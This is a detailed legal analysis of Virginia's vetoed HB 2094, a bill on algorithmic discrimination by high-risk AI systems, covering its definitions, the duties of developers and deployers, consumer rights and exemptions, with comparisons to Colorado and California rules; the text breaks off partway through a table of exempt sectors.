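# Virginia HB 2094, the High-Risk AI Developer and Deployer Act: design and provisions

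## What the bill was and which AI systems it covered

House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, was a 2025 Virginia bill to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI systems that businesses use to decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a home. Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado sponsored it. The bill was modelled on the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which made Colorado the first state with a comprehensive law on discrimination by high-risk AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia*. Virginia's General Assembly passed HB 2094 on 20 February 2025. Its requirements were due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025.

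Those duties would have applied only to "high-risk" systems, and most of the argument over the bill was about how few systems that term might cover. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), gives just over two of its eight pages to definitions. The definitions depend on one another, and a system could fall outside the bill's coverage at any of several points.

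### The harm, the parties and the decisions

The bill targeted "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as any use of AI that leads to "unlawful differential treatment or impact" to the disadvantage of a person or group on a protected ground. The grounds include race, sex, religion, age, disability, sexual orientation, national origin, veteran status, limited English proficiency and any other class protected by state or federal law. The word "unlawful" ties the definition to discrimination that other laws already forbid, and the inclusion of "impact" means the discrimination need not be intentional.

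Three things fell outside the definition:

- a company's testing of its own system, if the sole purpose is to find or prevent discrimination or otherwise to ensure compliance with the law;
- widening a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination;
- the acts of private clubs that are not in fact open to the public, an exception borrowed from the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

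The bill defined an "artificial intelligence system" as one based on machine learning, meaning statistical models derived from data. Colorado's 2024 act says only "machine-based". The difference could matter for older software. A program that applies a hand-written rule, such as "reject any applicant with an income below three times the rent", learns nothing from data, so on a plain reading the Virginia bill would not have covered it.

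A "developer" was a person doing business in Virginia who built a high-risk system and made it available to deployers or consumers there. A company that intentionally and substantially modified someone else's system also counted. For an ordinary AI system, a substantial modification was a deliberate change that created a new material risk of algorithmic discrimination. The threshold was lower for a general-purpose model (one that performs many distinct tasks and can go into many products), where a new reasonably foreseeable risk or a material change of purpose was enough. Deployers could still customise a tool for legitimate business reasons if they kept to its purpose and did not materially change the risk. Changes a system made to itself through continued learning also did not count if the deployer had planned for them in its first impact assessment, the written analysis of the system's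 risks.

The bill defined a "deployer" as a person doing business in Virginia that used a high-risk system to make a consequential decision there. It defined a "consumer" as a Virginia resident acting only in an individual or household context, and expressly excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context".

A "consequential decision" was one with a material legal effect, or a similarly significant one, on whether a consumer gets or is refused any of nine things:

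1. parole, probation, a pardon or other release from prison or court supervision
2. a place in education or an educational opportunity
3. access to employment
4. a loan or another financial service
5. access to health care
6. housing
7. insurance
8. marital status
9. a legal service

Separate exemptions for banks, insurers and health care providers would have narrowed the coverage of this list. The list also covers only decisions about whether people get the things it names, while Colorado's 2024 act also covers decisions on "the cost or terms of" the things on its own list. A lender whose software approved everyone but charged some borrowers a higher rate would probably have been making consequential decisions in Colorado but not in Virginia.

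### The coverage test

The bill defined a high-risk system as one "specifically intended" to "autonomously make" a consequential decision or to be a "substantial factor" in one.

Under HB 2094, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it was "specifically intended" to do, whereas under Colorado's act it depends on what the system does "when deployed". The definition does not specify whose intention counts. The law firm Alston & Bird took it to be the developer's, so a system might fall outside the bill even if a deployer was using it for a high-risk purpose. That is the natural reading, though perhaps not the only one. The drafters specified "the developer's intended uses" in the passage on impact assessments but included no such qualifier in the definition, so the Attorney General, who alone could have enforced the bill, might have argued that the definition also covers a deployer's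 intention.

"Autonomously make" has no definition. In ordinary usage it describes software that decides by itself.

"Substantial factor" has three parts, and a factor had to meet all of them. An AI system must generate it, it must be capable of altering the outcome, and it must be what the bill calls the "principal basis" of the decision. (The drafting is clumsy here: literally, the factor "uses the principal basis". A further sentence makes the meaning plain enough by including any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a consumer that serves as the principal basis for deciding.)

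The bill defined "principal basis" as the use of a high-risk system's output in decision-making "without (i) human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or (ii) meaningful human consideration. This is much narrower than the everyday sense of the term, which is the main reason among several. An AI score that counted for 90 per cent of a decision would not have been its principal basis if a person had properly considered the rest.

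The definitions are also circular. Whether a system is high-risk can depend on whether its output is a substantial factor, which in turn depends on whether the output is the principal basis. But the bill defines "principal basis" as the use of an output of a high-risk system, so applying the test requires already knowing whether the system is high-risk. This doesn't affect systems that decide autonomously, because they qualify without meeting the "principal basis" definition. For all other systems, a court would have had to fix the text, most likely by reading "high-risk artificial intelligence system" in the definition of "principal basis" as "artificial intelligence system". Otherwise, only systems already high-risk because they decide autonomously could supply a principal basis, and the "substantial factor" test would be redundant.

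### Excluded functions and technologies

Even if a system met this test, the bill excluded it if it was intended to do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect decision-making patterns or deviations from them, or perform a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision. Colorado's 2024 act has only the procedural-task and pattern-detection exclusions. It also denies the pattern-detection exclusion to systems meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review, a limit HB 2094 lacks. HB 2094 does not define any of the four functions. "Preparatory task" seems the most open to broad interpretation, since much commercial scoring software is meant to prepare an assessment that someone else then makes.

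The bill then lists 19 technologies that are never high-risk:

| Group | Technologies |
| --- | --- |
| Security | Anti-fraud tools without facial recognition; anti-malware; anti-virus; cybersecurity; firewalls; spam and robocall filters |
| Office software and storage | Calculators; databases; data storage; spell-checkers; spreadsheets |
| Internet infrastructure | Domain registration; website loading; networking; web caching; web hosting and similar technology |
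| Other products | AI-enabled video games; autonomous vehicles |
| Chatbots | Conversational technology subject to a use policy |

Most of these are uncontroversial, and WilmerHale described the list as Colorado's with autonomous vehicles added. That passes over a difference in how the two lists work. In Colorado's 2024 act the listed technologies are out *unless* they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. HB 2094 has no "unless". An anti-fraud model that blocked loan applications by itself would have stayed outside the bill, provided that it did not use facial recognition. (Checking a known customer's selfie against an identity document does not count as facial recognition under the bill; matching an unknown face against a database does.)

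The chatbot exclusion has two conditions. The technology must communicate with consumers in natural language in order to give information, make referrals or recommendations, and answer questions. It must also be subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits generating discriminatory or unlawful content, though the exclusion does not require the policy to be effective. The text also does not limit the exclusion to chatbots that only inform and recommend. A rental agency could have claimed it for a chatbot that answered questions about an apartment and also screened the people asking, although a court might well have ruled that screening is a different purpose.

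### Four cases

The first example, a landlord who uses machine-learning software to reject prospective tenants, is the bill's central case. Housing is on the bill's list of covered areas, the applicants are acting in a household context, and the software is designed to make the decision and does so without human review.

If a clerk must click "approve" on each of the software's outputs and does so without reading them, whether the bill covers the system depends on the word "or" in the definition of principal basis. An output meets that definition when it is used without (i) human involvement or (ii) meaningful human consideration. On one reading, the absence of either is enough. The clerk considers nothing, so the output is the principal basis and the system is covered. On the other reading, both must be absent, as "without food or water" usually means. The clerk is a form of human involvement,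 so the system is not covered.

The usual argument that every phrase in a statute should have some effect does not settle this. A decision with no human in it also has no human consideration in it, so (i) is redundant if either failing is enough, and (ii) is redundant if both are necessary. The bill's closing instruction to construe consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly favors coverage. Saul Ewing's *Virginia Passes Second Of Its Kind AI Anti-Discrimination Statute* is consistent with this reading. It describes the bill as covering systems that operate "without meaningful human oversight", and clicking without reading hardly counts as meaningful oversight.

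It is less clear whether the bill covered résumé-ranking tools. It treated decisions about "access to employment" as consequential, but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an employment context, and law firms disagreed about how to reconcile the two. WilmerHale saw "a carve-out for employers using AI". Ogletree Deakins reasoned that a job applicant is still a consumer, because an applicant is a private individual looking for work for personal reasons, but that an employee whose employer monitors productivity with AI probably is not. Saul Ewing thought the bill was likely to cover terminations as well as hirings. Ogletree's reading seems the best of the three, because "access to employment" would cover almost nobody if applicants were not consumers, and dismissal is hard to separate from an employment context.

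That covers the applicant, but not necessarily the tool. Suppose the tool ranks 400 résumés and a recruiter reads the top 20. The ranking looks like the principal basis for rejecting the 380 applicants whose résumés no one opened, but not for decisions about the other 20. The vendor could argue that the product was only intended to assist recruiters, or that ranking is a preparatory task. If a court accepted either argument, the bill would not cover the tool at all, even for its effect on the 380.

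Parole came first on the bill's list of consequential decisions, but a parole board would not have been a deployer. A deployer had to be a "person", and that term excluded "any government or political subdivision". A company that sold a risk score only to parole boards might not have been a developer either, because a developer had to make its system available "to deployers or consumers". The parole category might therefore have covered only private contractors that themselves decided on someone's release from supervision. Marital status, which courts and public officials largely control, had the same problem.

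A separate bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2046* (2025), dealt with government use and had Maldonado among its patrons. As introduced, it defines developers and deployers as public bodies and uses the same "specifically intended" trigger as HB 2094. Its list of consequential decisions includes essential government services but not parole. HB 2094 named parole but did not bind the state.

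### The argument over loopholes

Consumer groups that supported the purpose of HB 2094 opposed it largely because of these definitions. In a letter of 11 February 2025 to a Senate committee, Consumer Reports (2025), the non-profit product-testing and advocacy organisation, objected that developers could "sidestep this law entirely" by marketing a tool as assisting in decisions. It also objected that a deployer that wrongly convinced itself that a tool was not the principal basis of its decisions would owe no disclosures about the tool, leaving an enforcer little chance of discovering the mistake. Consumer Reports proposed returning to Colorado's wording and deleting all four excluded functions, warning that a company might call even résumé scoring a "narrow procedural task".

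The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, joined other consumer privacy advocates in a letter asking senators to oppose the bill unless they amended it (EPIC, 2025). After the vote, EPIC argued in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) that companies could "self-select out of complying". Its summary of which systems the bill covered mentions only those intended to decide autonomously and omits the "substantial factor" criterion. This overstates EPIC's point, though not by much, given the bill's definition of "principal basis".

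Both groups cited New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools and similarly leaves employers to judge whether their own tools count. Consumer Reports pointed to research at Cornell University that found very little affirmative compliance and attributed this partly to the definition of "substantial factor" in the city's rules. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one city's hiring rule and the definition was only part of the explanation. But an ambiguous definition can lead even a company acting in good faith to choose the convenient answer, since it classifies its own system before anyone else sees it. A further weakness of HB 2094 was that its rule placing the burden of proof on companies applied only to the exemptions in its exemptions section. The rule did not cover the functions and technologies excluded in the definitions section, so the Attorney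 General would presumably have had to prove that a system was high-risk.

Supporters had a different kind of decision in mind, with Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which testified for Maldonado's bills, describing the growing use of AI in "fully-automated life-altering decisions". The coalition's *Victory in Virginia* (2025) quotes Jaisimha as saying that the measures balanced Virginians' security with "the assurance and clarity that the state's growing tech sector needs". Software companies had been pressing for a similar trigger elsewhere. Their trade association, BSA (2024), proposed redrafting Colorado's definition around a system's intended purpose. This approach has merit because a developer knows what it built a product to do but cannot know every use a customer will find for it.

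If the danger lies in decisions made without a human, the bill's test for which AI systems it covers is roughly the right breadth, and its flaws are only in the drafting. But the bill leaves out much of what it should cover if scores and rankings that people tend to follow are equally dangerous. Supporters' claim that the bill is clear is the weaker part of their case, because the bill contains a circular definition and an "or" that careful readers could interpret in opposite ways.

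### Colorado's trigger, then and now

Under Colorado's 2024 act, an AI output is a substantial factor if it "assists in making" a consequential decision and could alter the outcome. It need only be "a basis" for the decision, so the cases of the rubber-stamping clerk and the résumé tool would have been fairly easy to decide. That act never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It drops the "high-risk" category and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead, mainly through documentation, notices and consumer rights.

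| | Virginia HB 2094 (vetoed) | Colorado, 2024 act (replaced) | Colorado, 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counts | Specific intention | Effect when deployed | Actual use |
| Weight of the AI output | Principal basis, with no human review or no meaningful consideration | Assists in the decision and could alter it | More than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome |
| Workers | Employees out; applicants disputed | Any Colorado resident | Employees and job applicants named |
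| Chatbots | Out, if a policy bars discriminatory or unlawful content | Out on a similar condition, unless they decide or are a substantial factor | Out only if not meant for consequential decisions and if a policy bars that use |

The new Colorado law is narrower than the old one in several respects, but its test for which systems are covered is still much broader than Virginia's. It lists ranking, scoring and recommending as ways to materially influence a decision. It excludes narrow procedural tasks only if they neither generate a prediction or inference about a consumer nor materially influence the decision, which closes the gap that worried Consumer Reports.

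California's approach is closer to Virginia's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's new privacy regulations cover technology that a business uses to make a significant decision without human involvement. Under the regulations, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves outputs without reading them would not meet this standard. A similar definition could have settled the hardest ambiguity in Virginia's bill.

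Both states' rules start on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (20 November 2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had noted that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI might delay Colorado's start date. Colorado's rules were also still in draft that autumn. The state's Department of Law issued interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for that hearing on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the department to narrow the draft's presumption of "material influence" and to give businesses at least twelve months after the final rules before any obligations under them began.

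## What developers and deployers would have had to do

HB 2094 would have imposed duties on both the company that made a covered system (the developer, § 59.1-608 of the final text) and the company that used it (the deployer, § 59.1-609). Both sections pair a general duty of care with specific requirements. A company that met the specific requirements would have been presumed to have met the general duty too.

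### The duty of care

The general duty was to use "a reasonable duty of care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The usual phrase is "reasonable care", which is how WilmerHale summarised it. On that reading, a discriminatory result would not by itself have put a company in breach. The Attorney General would have had to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a risk it knew of or should have foreseen.

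The developer's duty covered only risks "arising from the intended and contracted uses". If a vendor sold software for screening tenants and a customer used it to choose between job applicants, the vendor would have owed no duty of care for that use, even if it was easy to foresee. The word "and" might narrow the duty further, to uses that the vendor both intended and wrote into the contract. The deployer's duty was not limited to intended or contracted uses.

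In an enforcement action, the court would have presumed that a company used reasonable care if it had complied with its section of the bill. The presumption was rebuttable, so the Attorney General could still have won with evidence of carelessness, such as emails showing that a landlord's staff noticed the software refused nearly every disabled applicant and kept using it. Read literally, though, the presumption would have been useless, because a company had to comply with the whole section to earn it, including the duty of care itself. *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, a comparison of Virginia and Colorado by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, makes this point about the similar presumption in Colorado's 2024 act. A court would presumably have required compliance only with the section's other provisions.

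Consumer groups objected to the whole approach. Consumer Reports (2025) argued that civil rights laws forbid discrimination outright, whereas this bill would give a company the presumption for completing some largely procedural steps, whether or not its system discriminated. It asked senators to prohibit discrimination instead, or at least to drop the presumption so that the standard of care could rise as bias testing became cheaper. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America also wanted a prohibition and no presumption.

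Consumer Reports also feared that courts would apply the weaker standard to existing civil rights law. The last clause of the final text largely addresses this concern. It preserves liability under laws that predate July 2026 and forbids reading the bill as modifying those claims, as shown in AGORA's archive copy, *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025). A rejected tenant could still have sued under existing housing discrimination law, and complying with HB 2094 would not have shielded the landlord from liability.

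The presumption is harder to defend because the bill set no limit on how biased a product could be. A developer could have disclosed a serious risk, described modest steps to reduce it, sold the product and kept the presumption until the Attorney General rebutted it.

### The developer's documents

A developer could not have supplied a high-risk system to a deployer or another developer without making certain documents available. The bill sets them out in overlapping lists, which together come to:

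- a statement of the system's intended uses, with its purpose, benefits and intended outputs;
- its known limitations, including foreseeable risks of discrimination from the intended uses;
- an account of how the developer evaluated it, before release, for performance and for mitigation of discrimination;
- the developer's steps to reduce those risks;
- instructions on how people should use the system, how they should not, and how to monitor it;
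- anything else reasonably necessary to understand the outputs and watch for discrimination.

The developer would also have had to give a deployer, as far as "feasible and necessary", the material it needed for its impact assessment. This could be system cards (short descriptions of a system and its testing) or the developer's own assessments. A company that built a system only for its own use would generally not have had to produce these documents. If several developers contributed to a system, each would have been responsible only for its own part.

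Consumer Reports complained that these duties required developers to document their systems but not to test them. It proposed requiring developers to test for disparate impact (a worse outcome for a protected group, intended or not) and to withhold products with unjustified disparities. The complaint slightly understates the bill, because requiring developers to describe how they evaluated a system implies that they must evaluate it. But the bill prescribes no method of evaluation and does not forbid the sale of a product that performed badly in the evaluation.

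The bill's final text did not expressly require the documents to cover training data. Alston & Bird notes that Colorado's 2024 act required a summary of the types of data used in training. The firm also lists data governance among the items that both states would have required, but Virginia's final text contains no such item. An earlier version, the January committee substitute of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), called for a summary of how the developer checked its data sources for bias. The omission matters because a model trained on landlords' past decisions can reproduce their prejudices. A deployer might have argued to the developer, its supplier, that it needed to know about the training data to understand the outputs.

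HB 2094 left a similar gap after the sale. Suppose a vendor discovered, a year after release, that its software was refusing older applicants at an unusual rate. Colorado's 2024 act would have required the vendor to tell the state's attorney general and the vendor's known customers within 90 days. HB 2094 would have given developers 90 days to update their documents after an intentional and substantial modification, but a discovery about an unchanged product would not have triggered that deadline. The vendor would have had to tell new customers, because it could not supply the system without disclosing known risks. For existing customers, the bill had only the duty of care, which might well have required a warning but did not mention one.

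### Labelling synthetic content

The section on developers also contains a labelling rule that has little to do with discrimination. It applied to high-risk systems that generate or substantially modify synthetic content, meaning images, audio, video and, where practicable, text that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. The developer had to make the outputs identifiable to consumers, using industry-standard tools or its own. A hidden watermark would apparently have been enough, as long as the developer applied it when the system generated the output. The outputs also had to meet any applicable accessibility requirements, as far as reasonably feasible.

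Exceptions would have removed most of the labeling requirement. It would not have applied to content that consisted only of text, informed the public on a matter of public interest, or was unlikely to mislead a reasonable person. Systems that assist with standard editing, do not substantially alter the developer's input data, or help detect or prosecute crime as the law allows would also have been exempt. Developers could have labeled evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works in a way that did not spoil their display or enjoyment.

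Shook, Hardy & Bacon expected the exceptions to limit the rule's effect. The restriction to high-risk systems would have limited it at least as much. An ordinary image generator does not decide who gets a job or a home, so its developer would have had no obligations under the rule. The rule might have covered an AI interviewer that had a realistic synthetic face and rejected candidates by itself, but there are probably few such products.

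### The deployer's program and impact assessment

Before using a high-risk system for a consequential decision, a deployer would have needed a risk management policy and a program to carry it out. The policy had to specify the principles, processes and personnel for identifying, reducing and documenting foreseeable risks of discrimination. Both had to be reasonable in the light of one of four benchmarks:

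1. the latest AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency;
2. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation;
3. another recognised framework at least as stringent as the bill's own requirements;
4. a framework that the Attorney General designated, at least as stringent as NIST's.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance built around four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's general policies and procedures, while "map", "measure" and "manage" can apply to a particular system and roughly mean identifying its risks, assessing them and acting on them. Because the bill refers to the framework's "latest version", NIST, a federal agency, could have changed what counted as reasonable under a state discrimination law without a vote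 by Virginia's legislature. NIST has since begun revising the framework, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects.

The bill made no allowance for small businesses. Colorado's 2024 act partly exempted deployers with the equivalent of fewer than 50 full-time employees if they did not train the system on their own data, and it made size a factor in judging a deployer's program. Shook, Hardy & Bacon thought omitting such factors made Virginia's test of reasonableness more demanding. NIST wrote its framework for organisations of all sizes, so a landlord with six apartments could have argued for a shorter policy than a national chain's, but would still have needed one.

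The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment, with eight required contents:

1. the system's purpose, uses, context and benefits, plus any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the deployer's steps against it;
2. for an assessment after deployment, whether the uses of the updated system matched the developer's intended uses;
3. the categories of input data, and the outputs;
4. the categories of any data that the deployer used to customise the system;
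5. the metrics for performance and known limitations;
6. transparency measures, including any that tell consumers when the system is in use;
7. monitoring after deployment, and safeguards for users;
8. an analysis of validity and reliability by standard industry practice, again with the metrics.

Some of these items overlap. The first assessment was due before deployment, so it could only have described the monitoring in item 7 as a plan. Item 8 is the most demanding. A landlord using a tenant-screening tool would have had to examine whether a low score predicts unpaid rent and whether similar applicants get similar scores. Few landlords could have done that without the vendor's help, so the developer's duty to supply material for the assessment mattered.

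Colorado's 2024 act required an assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Virginia would have required one before first use and another before the deployer used a "significant update" to make a consequential decision. Alston & Bird pointed out that the bill does not define that term. The January substitute defined it as an update that considerably changed the system's use or key functions and also created a new or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Without that definition, a vendor that retrained its model every month could not have known whether each version would require its customers to do another assessment. A deployer whose system never changed could have gone years on a single assessment, even if its applicant pool had changed considerably.

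One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and a deployer could reuse an assessment made under another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one the bill required. One sentence of the bill requires the deployer to keep the assessment and its records for three years, but another requires it to keep the records, including the raw data from performance tests, for as long as it uses the system and at least three years afterwards. Alston & Bird sensibly suggested following the longer period.

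The deployer would also have had to make readily available a summary of how it managed discrimination risks, though not necessarily on a website. It would have had 30 days to correct its disclosures after a developer told it of a substantial modification. A deployer that substantially modified a system itself would also have taken on the developer's documentation duties.

### Compliance through a framework

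The bill would also have presumed that a high-risk system met "related requirements" if it conformed to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, "or parts thereof". This provision appears three times, in the rules for developers, risk management programs and impact assessments.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon read the presumption as covering only those requirements that a provision of the framework also addresses. The word "related" supports this reading, although "or parts thereof" could suggest that following one part of a framework would earn the presumption for every requirement. Under the firm's reading, a landlord that followed only NIST's guidance on measurement could have claimed the presumption for the metrics in its impact assessment, but not for its notices to applicants.

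Even on that reading, the sentence is hard to apply. NIST wrote its framework for organisations and set no pass mark, so it is unclear what it would mean for a piece of software to conform. The other "recognized" frameworks had to be as stringent as the bill when a deployer used one as the benchmark for its program, but not for this purpose. The text also does not specify whether the Attorney General could rebut this presumption, although it does so for the duty of care.

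A company might also have been able to combine the two presumptions. It could have cited a framework to show that it met the specific requirements, then cited its compliance with those requirements to show that it had used reasonable care. It is unclear whether presumed compliance would have been enough for the second step, but defendants would surely have argued that it was.

### Notices, reasons and appeals

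A deployer would have had to notify a consumer by the time it used a high-risk system "to interact with" that consumer. The notice would have had to state the system's purpose and nature, the nature of the decision and the deployer's contact details. It would also have had to explain in plain language which personal characteristics the system assesses, how it assesses them, why they are relevant, what part people play and how the automated parts inform the decision.

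The notice would have been useful, but Consumer Reports doubted that many people would get it. It gave the example of a landlord who uses AI to rate applicants, who deal with the landlord and never interact with the software. Alston & Bird's summary instead ties the notice to deployment of the system, which is closer to Colorado's rule than to Virginia's wording. Because the bill said to construe consumer protections broadly, a court might have counted filling in an online form as interaction if the answers went straight to the software, but probably not handing a paper form to a letting agent.

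After the decision, the deployer had to send it to the consumer without undue delay, whether or not it was favourable. Further rights depended on two conditions. The decision had to be adverse, and the deployer had to have based it on personal data "beyond information that the consumer provided directly". Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) leaves out the second condition, but WilmerHale and Shook, Hardy & Bacon both include it, and the text is clear. A consumer who met both conditions would have received:

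- the principal reasons for the decision, including how and how far the AI system contributed, the type of data it processed and the sources of that data;
- an opportunity to correct inaccurate personal data;
- an opportunity to appeal, with human review "if technically reasonable and practicable".

The qualification applies only to the human review, so where that was impracticable, a deployer would still have had to offer an appeal but could perhaps have just run the software again. The bill sets no deadline for deciding an appeal. A deployer could also have refused an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer", for instance because delay might endanger the consumer's life. Consumer Reports and EPIC wanted this exception removed. Consumer Reports argued, convincingly, that people for whom an appeal is a bad idea can choose not to appeal.

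The bill grants the right to correct data "pursuant to the provisions of" Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, the state's general privacy law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon took this to limit the right to situations that the privacy law already covers. According to the Code of Virginia's *Scope; exemptions*, that law applies to businesses that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue from selling such data. It exempts many financial institutions and health care bodies, all non-profits and higher-education institutions, and data that a business collects from job applicants for their applications. On this reading, the right would not have applied to many of the consequential decisions that the bill lists.

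The other reading is that "pursuant to" incorporates only the privacy law's procedure. The Code of Virginia's *Personal data rights; consumers* gives a business 45 days to respond to a request, extendable once by another 45. This reading gives more effect to the bill's words and fits its instruction on broad construction, but someone applying for an apartment could face a long wait of up to 90 days for a response.

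### A refused tenant

In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells machine-learning software that predicts which tenants will fall behind on rent. In testing, the vendor finds that the software gives lower scores to people whose income comes from disability benefits. A landlord with 60 apartments buys the software and lets it accept or refuse applicants without human review. The software refuses one applicant. This example assumes that the bill is in force and that no exemption applies.

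The vendor must disclose the disability finding to the landlord as a known risk, along with its other documents and whatever it has done to address the risk. Before the first application, the landlord must adopt a risk management policy and program and complete an impact assessment. It can take much of the assessment from the vendor's material, but it must record its own response to the disclosed risk. If it does nothing, the Attorney General has good evidence for rebutting the presumption that the landlord used reasonable care. The landlord must also make its summary of risk management available and, if the application form counts as an interaction, give the applicant notice.

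In the first version of the case, the software also obtains a credit history from a reporting company, and the history includes someone else's debt. The landlord must tell the applicant that the software made the decision, that it used credit data, and where the data came from. The applicant can appeal, and the landlord would struggle to argue that human review was impracticable, since a person could easily read one file. But no provision makes the landlord hold the apartment during the appeal.

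The right to correct data is more doubtful, because the landlord is probably too small for the Consumer Data Protection Act, which also exempts the use of consumer reports to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates and authorises it. The federal act fills most of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells landlords that tenant background checks are consumer reports under that act. According to the FTC (2023), a landlord who refuses someone because of such a report, even if it was only a minor factor, must send an adverse action notice explaining the right to dispute errors. HB 2094 would therefore mainly have added the explanation of the software's role and the appeal.

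In the second version, the software uses only the applicant's own answers, one of which is that the applicant lives on disability benefits.

| What the applicant would get | With third-party credit data | With only the applicant's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision, without undue delay | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons, the software's role and data sources | Yes | No |
| Correction under HB 2094 | Doubtful | No |
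| Appeal | Yes, with human review if practicable | No |
| Federal adverse action notice | Yes | Probably not, without a consumer report |

The distinction makes some sense, because people know what they wrote on a form but may not know what a credit file contains. But that is a reason to let people correct errors in their data, and this applicant's data has no errors. The applicant's complaint is that the software counts an accurate answer about disability benefits against them, which is much closer than a mistaken debt to the harm the bill was meant to prevent. If the applicant used a paper form, the landlord might never have had to reveal that software made the decision.

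The applicant could argue that answers typed into the vendor's website do not go "directly" to the landlord. That might work, although a court could treat the vendor as the landlord's agent. The applicant could also argue that the software's risk score is itself personal data that the applicant did not supply. The bill does not define personal data, but if a score were enough, nearly every decision by a scoring system would meet the condition, and the condition would have almost no effect.

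If a landlord is large enough to be covered by Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, rental applicants already have the right to correct their personal data and to opt out of profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But the opt-out is of little use to applicants who do not know that software is making the decision.

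## Exemptions and enforcement by the Attorney General

The refused tenant's case depends on no exemption applying, which is a fair assumption for most landlords but not for banks, insurers or hospitals. Section 59.1-610 of the Virginia General Assembly's final text contains eleven subsections of exemptions, which protect certain activities or information, or exclude whole sectors and kinds of system from the bill.

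### Protected activities

The longest subsection lists thirteen things that the bill could not "restrict" a developer or deployer from doing:

- complying with other laws or with official investigations, cooperating with law enforcement, and pursuing or defending legal claims;
- providing a product or service that a consumer specifically requested, performing a contract with a consumer, and taking steps at a consumer's request before a contract;
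- protecting someone's life or physical safety, responding to fraud, harassment or security incidents, and acting against child sexual abuse material or other illegal activity;
- research in the public interest under independent ethical oversight, and public health measures with suitable safeguards;
- helping another company comply with the bill.

A shorter subsection does the same for internal research, product recalls, repairs of technical errors, and internal operations that consumers would reasonably expect. Another rules out any obligation that "adversely affects the legally protected rights or freedoms of any person", including free speech.

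Nearly every decision the bill covers starts with someone applying for something, so the items about consumer requests could have exempted most of what it regulates. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* lists "AI use in response to a consumer request" among the exclusions, without qualification. A narrower reading seems better, because having to send a notice does not restrict a landlord's ability to let an apartment, and refusing an applicant is hardly providing the service requested. On this reading, the exemption would have mattered only where a duty interfered with the protected activity, for example if explaining a decision would have alerted a suspected fraudster.

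### Trade secrets and other withheld information

Companies did not have to disclose trade secrets, information that might create a security risk, or other material that state or federal law protects as confidential or proprietary. The bill defined a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The way a tenant-screening model weighs its inputs could easily qualify. Companies were also exempt from the bill's duties where complying would violate an evidentiary privilege, such as attorney-client privilege.

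A company that withheld or redacted information had to notify "the subject of disclosure", presumably whoever would have received the information, and give its basis for withholding it. A refused rental applicant might therefore have learned that the landlord was withholding part of the explanation as a trade secret, but not what that part contained.

EPIC complained that companies could withhold whatever they "decide is" confidential or proprietary. This criticism omits the bill's requirement that state or federal law protect the information. However, that requirement may not apply to information that poses a "security risk", a term the bill does not define.

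The objection about the Attorney General is stronger. Companies could withhold trade secrets even from an official investigation, as long as they said that was why. Consumer Reports pointed out that the Attorney General's office doesn't compete with anyone and, as the only enforcer, needs the information. The bill already exempted material given to the office from Virginia's freedom of information law. It also borrowed its investigation procedure from the state's antitrust act, and the Code of Virginia's *Investigation by Attorney General of suspected violations* makes it a misdemeanor for the office to break the secrecy of an investigation. Given those safeguards, it is hard to see what the extra exception was for. The Attorney General could have disputed a trade secret claim, but would have had to do so without seeing the material.

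### Exempt sectors and systems

The remaining exemptions depend on who a company is, or on who has approved, bought or supervised its system.

| Who or what | Condition for the exemption |
| --- | --- |
| Banks, credit unions, savings institutions and mortgage lenders, with their affiliates, subsidiaries and service providers | A state or federal regulator has jurisdiction over them under published guidance or regulations that apply to the use of high-risk AI |
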